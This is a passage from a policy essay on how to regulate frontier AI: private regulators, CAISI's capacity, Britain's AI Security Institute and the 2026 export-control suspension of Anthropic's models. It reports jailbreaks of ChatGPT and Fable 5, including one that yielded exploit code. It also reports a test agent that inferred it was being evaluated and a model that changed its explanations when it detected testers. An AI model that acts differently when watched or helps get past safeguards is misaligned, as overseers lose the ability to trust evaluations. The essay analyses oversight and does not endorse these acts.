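One weakness of Thomas's design is that only the SRO's board could remove a board member, although the supervising agency could punish the SRO for neglecting its duties. The Fifth Circuit listed the SEC's power to remove FINRA's governors for cause as one reason FINRA is under firmer control than the horseracing authority. Congress could likewise let the agency supervising an AI SRO remove board members for serious misconduct or neglect, but not over policy.

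Under grid law, a NERC fine cannot take effect until at least 31 days after NERC notifies FERC, which gives FERC time to review it. An AI regulator could use the same rule for its fines.

Blocking a release is harder, because a 31-day wait would let the developer sell the model in the meantime. Congress could solve this by forbidding release until the agency had acted on the SRO's test report, and giving the agency perhaps ten days to act. The SRO would then only advise, and the block would come from the law and the agency. The Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company calculated telephone subsidy charges but the government made the decision. The comparison is not exact, because that company mostly did arithmetic, whereas an AI tester would have to judge whether a safeguard was good enough.

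Delaying a release may also be less likely than a fine to require a jury trial. *Jarkesy* concerned money penalties, and an order to wait or add a safeguard is more like an injunction, which judges traditionally issue without a jury. A release veto could therefore be easier to defend in court than a large fine, though it is far more controversial politically.

### From 3,200 brokers to about five developers

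FINRA could lose any of its 3,200 member firms, even a large one, and keep operating. If the firms shared its $1.7 billion budget equally, each would pay about $530,000, or 0.03% of the total, though large firms pay much more in practice. If five developers shared the cost of an AI regulator equally, each would provide 20% of its income. Expelling one would also remove a fifth of the industry, perhaps including a model that hospitals and government agencies relied on. An AI regulator is therefore unlikely to expel a developer, and would need smaller penalties that it was willing to impose.

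Thomas's charge on computing would help with funding, but it would not end disputes about who pays. The horseracing authority billed the racing company Churchill Downs roughly $2 million, and the company sued. In April 2026 a federal court found the billing formula, which depended partly on prize money, "arbitrary and capricious", according to FBT Gibbons. The authority now charges by the number of starts. A cloud company with a much larger bill would have even more reason to sue, so Congress should put the formula for the computing charge in the statute.

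Having few members also makes it harder to spot a bad one. Under its rule on high-risk brokers, FINRA compares a firm with many similar firms. With only five developers to compare, a regulator cannot easily tell whether three serious incidents in a year is unusual, especially if the companies count incidents differently.

The larger difference is that an AI regulator would be looking for dangers that may never have caused harm before, using tests that nobody has fully validated, and there may be no complaints until it is too late to prevent the harm. People have understood securities fraud for centuries, and its victims usually complain once they notice that their money is gone, yet FINRA still missed the Stanford fraud after several warnings. The power grid is a closer comparison because its disasters are rare and affect people who had no part in causing them, although engineers can measure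 how cold it must get before a pipe freezes.

An AI regulator with only five member companies could easily afford a resident team at each, which FINRA cannot do with thousands of firms. A resident team would know the company well and see more than an examiner who visits once a year. But inspectors who spend years inside one company may come to see its problems as the company does, so the regulator would need to rotate them and set strict rules on their later employment.

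Confidential information would need more protection in AI than in most industries. On August 28, 2026, Churchill Downs asked the FTC to investigate the horseracing authority. Its request included allegations that the owner of a training center had improperly viewed confidential horse health records through the authority's website, according to The Daily Record's *Churchill Downs asks for probe over bets at MD training center* (2026). The allegations remain unproven. In AI, the equivalent would be a developer's employee, on loan to the SRO, reading about a rival's unreleased model. Thomas wants such loans to keep the SRO's knowledge current, so he would need to limit what those employees could see.

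### One regulator or several

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues from the history of securities regulation that a single private regulator for AI would gradually become a government agency in all but name. Under the 1934 securities law, the exchanges largely governed themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, described the government's role as keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. In 1975, after repeated failures, Congress expanded the SEC's control over rules and discipline. Cato concludes that the supervision needed to make a private regulator constitutional also brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that the private regulator was meant to avoid.

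The history is right, but the objection is weaker than it sounds. Much of the SEC's control consists of powers it rarely has to use, and FINRA still does most of the daily inspection of brokers. A private AI regulator could likewise hire testers at market salaries even if the government had to approve all its important decisions. The argument does undermine the hope that the regulator could block a model quickly without involving the government.

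Cato would replace the single regulator with several private testing bodies, each overseen by an agency that already has expertise in its subject. One for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models were covered and set a minimum standard for testing. At a minimum, a government agency would have to review any penalty or decision to block a release before it took effect.

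Dividing the tests among several bodies would bring more specialized knowledge to each one, and a mistake by one body would not affect all the others. But a frontier model can do both biology and hacking, so its developer would need to satisfy several regulators. Loss of control would be hard to assign to any of them, since no existing agency deals with it. Cato also wants the testers to compete, which could let developers choose the most lenient one. Cato acknowledges this risk and relies on CAISI's minimum standard to contain it. That standard would have to be detailed, because a tester can follow every required step without looking very hard for problems.

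Joseph Hoefer, who works for the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy, defends a single regulator in the Washington Examiner. He wants to "delegate expertise, not sovereignty", so the private body would test models, investigate failures and recommend action, but the government would decide whether a company could release a model. Hoefer would also keep members from deciding which companies the rules cover, because a few large developers could otherwise set the threshold to suit themselves.

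He and Cato therefore agree about who should make the final decision, and the courts seem to be moving toward the same view. That view is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Hassabis's plan, in which a private body's test result alone would keep a model off the market.

Hoefer would start with voluntary membership and let any compulsory system expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. The expiry date would force lawmakers to review the system's record, but it would also give the companies a regular chance to bargain for weaker rules. Five years could also be too short to reveal the system's flaws. NERC's standards had been compulsory for less than four years when cold weather in 2011 first exposed the gap in them, and a Congress reviewing them before that winter might have concluded that they were working well.

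## Can government staff test the models well and quickly enough?

Supporters of an industry-funded regulator say that the civil service pays too little and hires too slowly to keep up with the companies that build frontier models. Supporters of a government agency reply that only the government has the secret intelligence and cleared staff to test whether a model can help with weapons. Both sides can cite evidence from the records of CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that does similar work with several times CAISI's budget.

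### CAISI's money, staff and pay

The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the bills and company plans use the old name. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's available funding at about $15 million, because the center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spend over two years.

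The think tank estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic tests of American and foreign models, and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said at a hearing in July that CAISI needed closer to $100 million.

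CAISI probably has only around 30 employees, since the British institute has roughly 100, more than three times as many according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That fits CAISI's $15 million budget, which would cover about 43 technical employees at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 a year each, including overhead, and leave nothing for computing.

The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the cap that applies to most government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Thomas's benchmark for a good AI engineer, $1 million, is about five times the top of the scale. Agencies can pay senior researchers more under special authorities, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI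 surge capacity* (2025) concludes that the ceilings on those authorities would probably rule out competitive salaries for hundreds of specialists.

Slow hiring is easier to fix than low pay. Federal hiring typically takes months, but Congress already lets agencies skip most of the usual steps where candidates are scarce, as the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* explains. CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also has special authority to hire critical technical experts. A pending bill would extend that authority through 2035, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*.

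Some experts accept the lower pay. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director. Transformer reports that the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). CAISI has had no permanent director since.

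Higher salaries would not have kept Burns, because the government had already recruited him. His removal supports a different argument for an SRO, that a president could not dismiss its staff. It also weakens the case for simply giving CAISI more money, since the next director could be removed within a week for similar reasons.

### Forty evaluations and a halt to publication

CAISI has better access to models than its budget suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is roughly two a month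 since the first agreements.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain detailed information about them, and a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, and experts from other agencies take part.

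The argument from secrecy is therefore a good one, but the testers need not be civil servants, since employees of defense contractors also hold clearances. Information also doesn't reach everyone in government who needs it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and water systems, still lacked access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress.

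More seriously, CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments. It had released critical evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025 and May 2026. Transformer reports that the administration told it in June 2026 to stop publishing. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let publication continue "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

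The president's June order gave the NSA a larger role. It told three agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Secrecy is reasonable for the details of an attack, but it greatly weakens OpenAI's plan, which depends on disclosure. A president could defeat that plan simply by ordering the results kept secret, unless the statute required CAISI to publish at least a summary by a fixed date.

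Two former officials told AP that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings the industry dislikes, while others hope the connection will bring CAISI money and influence. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Emma Hatheway (2026) doubts CAISI's independence for another reason, which is that it tests by voluntary agreement and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. A law making testing compulsory would end CAISI's reliance on the industry's goodwill, but CAISI would still depend on the president.

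### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute is the best available test of whether a government body can do this work. It has £360 million of government money, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AP puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the institute's annual budget, which implies a budget of about $80 million a year, so the £360 million must cover several years. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending.

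In April 2026 the AI Security Institute was the only government organization outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It reported continued improvement on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system to find hidden text, and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The simulations are closer to real crime because an intruder has to get through several defenses in the right order, and one mistake can end the attack.

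The testing may have taken longer than six days, because the institute may have had the model before the announcement. But its staff can work quickly. They got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They then gave the company their results so that it could fix the weakness.

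According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI's findings could be classified, so the comparison may be a little unfair, but it suggests that a larger staff finds more vulnerabilities.

These results are evidence against the claim that government testers are too slow, at least for cyberattacks, where the whole test can run on computers. They are less informative about biological weapons, because government and private testers alike may have to watch people do experiments for weeks to learn whether a model helps a beginner in a laboratory.

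The institute has also recruited well. Its head of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) chose the job over one at a San Francisco technology company. Interesting work, early access to unreleased models and a public purpose can make up for part of the pay gap. They may not attract hundreds of people, but a staff of 100 seems to be enough to produce useful findings about the largest developers.

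An American agency with a veto would need more staff than the British institute to do the same amount of testing, because its testers would spend part of their time defending their work. The British institute cannot block a release, so companies have little reason to fight it and can treat its staff as free expert help. If a bad result could keep a product off the market, the developer's lawyers would question the method and the sample.

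### Agencies that charge fees and pay more

Congress has several times given direct regulators both higher pay and industry funding, the two advantages of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that matter most for testing. Thomas may be right that it has never given a direct regulator all of an SRO's advantages.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, has charged drug companies fees since 1992 and uses them to hire reviewers. The fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of its human drugs program. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data. In 2016 Congress also let the FDA pay some scientific and technical staff as much as the president's salary of $400,000.

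The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, is funded by fees from the banks it supervises and sets its own pay scale. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron fraud, to inspect auditors. Public companies and brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members. In 2010, according to the Supreme Court, the chairman earned $673,000 and the other members $547,000 each.

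The accounting board is legally a nonprofit corporation, so Thomas could argue that it isn't an ordinary agency. But audit firms have no votes on its board, and the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government when it ruled on the president's power over its members. Congress could copy this structure for AI if it wanted to pay high salaries without giving AI companies seats on the board. The accounting board's salaries are still below $1 million, though a public body might not need to match the full market rate.

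Developers could afford the fees. If five of them shared the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress recommends, each would pay $16.8 million, or less than 1% of sales for a company with $2 billion in AI revenue. If together they submitted 20 models a year, the cost would be $4.2 million per model, slightly less than the FDA charges for a new drug.

The FDA's fees came with deadlines. The agency aims to finish 90% of standard reviews within ten months and 90% of priority reviews within six. For most new drugs, that period starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete. With the extra reviewers, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's auditors. If the FDA misses a deadline, the company still has to wait for approval, whereas a developer under OpenAI's plan would not.

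Deadlines can also make reviewers careless. In a 2008 study, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. A testing agency could reduce this risk by letting staff extend a review for stated reasons that the developer could challenge.

Fees also give the industry some influence. Every five years, before Congress renews the fees, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the drug companies. An AI agency would be in a weaker position than the FDA because only about five companies would pay its fees, so Congress should set the fees and the main deadlines itself.

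OpenAI cites CHIPS for America, which Congress created in August 2022, as an example of fast government hiring. Within about a year, the Commerce Department had hired more than 140 people for the program, many from finance and industry. Early in 2025, the program lost a large part of its staff to dismissals and resignations. Special hiring powers can therefore build a competent office quickly, but they do not prevent it from losing staff when a new administration has other priorities.

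### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers a precedent for leaving technical judgments to the company being regulated. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let selected employees of manufacturers certify parts of their own company's aircraft on its behalf. These employees know the design well, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace them.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it. In 2016 Boeing let it move the tail much farther than originally designed, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Bad sensor readings led the software to force the nose down repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

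A House committee found in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. Some also knew about problems they did not report to the FAA.

Congress responded in December 2020 by keeping delegation but tightening the rules. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and those employees can speak directly to FAA staff. Managers who interfere with their work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls on their own. Congress also authorized money for the FAA to hire more of its own specialists.

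Google's FARO would at first rely on signed statements, an arrangement close to the one that failed at Boeing. An AI law could borrow the remedies for that failure fairly directly, by protecting the employee who signs for the developer from retaliation and by requiring the developer to report any change that makes a model more dangerous after the testers have seen it.

The regulator would still need enough experts to notice when a developer's explanation made no sense. An office of about 30 people could not repeat every developer's tests, but it could repeat a few chosen at random, and the developers would not know which ones.

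### Missed abilities and models that recognize tests

No tester, public or private, can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model's performance depends on the tools and instructions it receives, so a tester who chooses them badly may see it fail at an attack that a skilled criminal could get it to complete. The Institute for Progress notes that testers have to experiment to find the best setup, then read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn why it succeeded or failed. Sometimes a model fails because the test question is flawed.

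Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are even harder to test. Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that older tests checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. The agent might have made a serious mistake along the way, which only a record of every step would show.

Even a good test can't easily rule out rare behavior. If testers run a model n times and never see a dangerous act, they can be 95% confident only that the act occurs in fewer than about 3/n of runs. That limit is 1% after 300 runs and 0.01% after 30,000. With a limit of 0.01%, customers who ran the model ten million times a day could still see the act up to 1,000 times.

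That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same in use as in the test, which is no longer a safe assumption. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed-off computing environment on its research platform. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research history.

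The experiment shows that a test environment can contain enough clues for a model to distinguish it from ordinary work, but not that the agent behaved better because of what it had learned. GPT-6 Astra, however, did change its explanations when it detected testers.

Testers can make their tasks more like real use, or compare the results with records of what a model has done for customers. Developers hold those records, so a tester with a legal right to see them would have an advantage over one who needs the developer's permission. Congress could give that right to a government agency or to a self-regulatory organization.

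A test that finds a danger is much stronger evidence than one that finds none. If testers get a model to produce a working attack, the developer can dispute how much the attack matters, but not that the model can produce it. If testers find no danger, they may only have run out of time. It is therefore safer to let a regulator stop a release over a demonstrated danger than to let a developer advertise a clean result as official approval. A report of no danger should at least state how long the testers worked and which tools they gave the model.

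## What happened when Washington intervened in releases in 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to force two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market, although no AI statute gave the federal government that power. Most customers lost access to both models for more than two weeks. Ten days before the department acted, President Trump had signed an executive order that promised a voluntary review.

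### The executive order of June 2

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, bases the decision on a classified test of a model's cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered.

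A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This sharing may happen well before the public release. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

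The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so an official could still restrict a model under a different statute. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that a voluntary review can miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, so it's unclear how agencies would pay for some of the new work.

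### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, found a jailbreak, or a way around the model's safeguards, for Fable 5. On June 12 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House. The president agreed there was a problem, according to PBS, and his team acted the same day.

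At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to export either model to any country, or to give any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

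Lutnick had not restricted American users, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. With a week's notice, Anthropic might have kept serving customers whose employees' nationality it could verify.

### Is using a model an export?

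Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. His letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Commerce has used such notices fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Lutnick also relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

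The regulation he cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, but his order covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, thinks the models' reported abilities gave the fear some factual basis, but it calls a worldwide license requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

It is also doubtful whether a customer who uses a model receives an export, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A customer who types a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology alone is not a release.

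Commerce could reply that a rival laboratory can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though an engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation probably does not make ordinary use of a model an export.

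No court has settled the question. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued in late June, but Commerce withdrew the requirement about a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide. Another Secretary could therefore send the same kind of letter to another developer.

Export law, the legal basis for the order, also produced an odd remedy. It let Commerce act within hours, but only against foreigners. Americans could still use the model, even though an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy.

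### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, an adviser to the president on AI, gave the administration's account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". An official told Axios that the government had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company.

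People close to Anthropic give a different account, saying the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. One source told Fox Business that nobody had refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Amodei reportedly thought the jailbreak was not a serious risk, so he could have declined to withdraw the model but been willing to improve it. The fix took up to two and a half weeks, so a 90-minute deadline to fix or withdraw the model could only be met by withdrawing it. How much officials told him before the deadline is still disputed.

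They also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, and all eight could reproduce the one attack demonstration that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 did very little to stop a foreign intelligence service, which could have used one of the others. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

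Anthropic ran those tests itself, though, and its description of the jailbreak changed slightly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. On June 30, the company acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Writing such code may still be routine security work, but it is closer to what the government feared.

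The government had also examined Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic says federal officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers were among those who spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Officials may have learned something new from Amazon, but Anthropic had reason to be surprised.

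On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, what would persuade him to lift the order, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the export statute. Five weeks later Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would force a Secretary to answer most of these questions by requiring a written finding and a hearing.

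### How the restrictions ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon reported. The company says it does so more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, such as when users want help debugging their own software.

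Anthropic says that CAISI's testers examined the original and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's experts rated the original safeguards much more highly than its Secretary's order suggests. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments that month.

The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for government tests. DW reports that Lutnick, too, tied the end of the restrictions to security commitments from Anthropic. Under pressure, one company thus agreed to much of what the June 2 order had only invited developers to offer, and which a statute could have required of every developer.

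According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick described the two weeks of talks on X as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. This is a very loose standard for deciding whether the public may use a product. Another reported demand was too strict. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*, officials wanted Anthropic to patch every jailbreak before release, which Anthropic and independent security researchers consider impossible.

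OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol before release at the government's request, without any known order from Commerce, but called the government's reviews unsustainable. Hassabis also complained of improvised reviews in his July essay. A company can legally refuse such a request, but refusing is harder once officials have shown that they can take a competitor's model off the market.

### What one suspension can show

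Access ended nine hours after the government called Anthropic, so Washington can already act quickly in an emergency. A new statute would help more by allowing narrower orders than by speeding them up. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary could have restricted Fable 5's cybersecurity work and left the rest of the model available.

No one can know whether the suspension prevented an attack. The case also provides no evidence about open-weight models, because both models involved ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled.

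The two-week repair is also weak evidence of how long other dangers would take to fix. Anthropic was able to block one known technique with a classifier, but a developer might need much longer to correct a model that had learned to deceive its testers. One case cannot show how often officials would use such a power, or whether they would treat a company they liked the same way.

### The unpublished framework

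The June 2 order gave officials until August 1 to set the threshold for covered frontier models and design the voluntary review. They finalized the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September. On October 13, Conner (2026) noted in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not released it. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, and whether a developer could still share its models with foreign governments.

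The last question matters for safety as well as diplomacy. If the framework kept unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute, developers would lose one of their best outside testers.

Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system. The review is voluntary, but a developer that declines it and releases its model has to consider that Commerce might send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. Commercial pressure also pushes developers to take part. Trevor Horwitz, of the cybersecurity compliance firm TrustNet, said in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) that participation can become "an unofficial requirement". Other security executives expect government agencies and large companies to prefer reviewed models.

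The White House order disclaims mandatory licensing, and formally a developer need not wait for anybody's approval. But a developer could still face much of the burden of a license with few of its protections. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must usually give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing the license. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from that act. Anthropic took part in testing, reportedly received approval, and lost the model three days after releasing it.

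"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the pressure on developers but overstates what the law requires. Its accuracy also depends on the unpublished terms. The label is accurate if officials can keep asking for changes until they are satisfied, but exaggerated if developers can decline without consequences and the government cannot extend the 30 days.

The government has good reason to classify the cyber tests, since a developer could train a model to look weak on tests it had seen. Hiding the review procedure is much harder to justify, because publishing who decides, how long a review lasts and what happens when the government objects would tell an attacker almost nothing.

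### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

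The force has no reported power to test, approve or suspend a model. Its main task is the report on risks and the government's role, due in early February 2027. Under its charter, it must also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend better responses "under existing authorities". That phrase suggests it will rely on existing laws, perhaps including export control, rather than a new statute. Congress will have been in session for about a month when the report is due, so the report could help a bipartisan bill or give the White House a reason to oppose one.

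Clayton's priorities do not suggest a strict regulator. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal, adding that leading the field would help the country deal with the dangers. He has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

The June order came after months of conflict between Anthropic and the administration. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to remove its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it had reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge called the label "Orwellian". But in April a federal appeals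 court in Washington declined to lift the label, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*.

On the night of June 12, the journalist Albergotti (2026) raised the possibility in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the new restrictions were political retribution. This is more plausible because the letter applied only to Anthropic, although rivals' models could apparently do the same things, and because Sacks had publicly accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators.

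Other facts count against retribution. Amazon's warning gave officials an independent reason to act, and Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met with Amodei in April in what both sides called a productive meeting. The government also asked OpenAI for changes, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. Albergotti himself argues that Anthropic bears some responsibility, since it had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release. Retribution is possible but unproven. When an order's evidence and criteria are secret, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the motive is security or revenge.

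### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has traditionally tried to limit political influence by giving power to commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, sued after Trump dismissed her in March 2025 without alleging either. Since the Supreme Court decided her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has been able to dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, as Thomas explains in his design for a private AI regulator.

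The ruling made no difference to the June order, because Lutnick is a Cabinet secretary and presidents could always dismiss Cabinet secretaries. It matters for what Congress does next, because a new AI commission modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would be less independent of the White House than the SEC was a few years ago, even if its statute set fixed terms. The White House had already removed Collin Burns from CAISI after four days, so it may well dismiss AI commissioners too.

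A reasonable argument for presidential control is that voters can hold the president responsible if regulators wrongly block a valuable model or allow one that causes a disaster, whereas they cannot vote out a commissioner. The argument is weaker for technical findings than for the final decision. Voters gain nothing when an official changes a test result to please the president, and secrecy makes it hard for them to find out about the change.

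### A judge, a private board or published criteria

Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before a suspension. Had it been law in June, Commerce would have had to produce its evidence before the suspension, and a judge might have asked why a danger from foreign military intelligence justified cutting off an accountant in Canada. But judges often defer to the executive on national security. For example, the appeals court that declined to lift the Pentagon's label did not want to make the military keep "an unwanted vendor" during a conflict.

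Thomas's private board, which the president could not remove, might protect testers who reach unwelcome conclusions. But it would not have helped Anthropic in June, because Lutnick could use export law without any tester's agreement.

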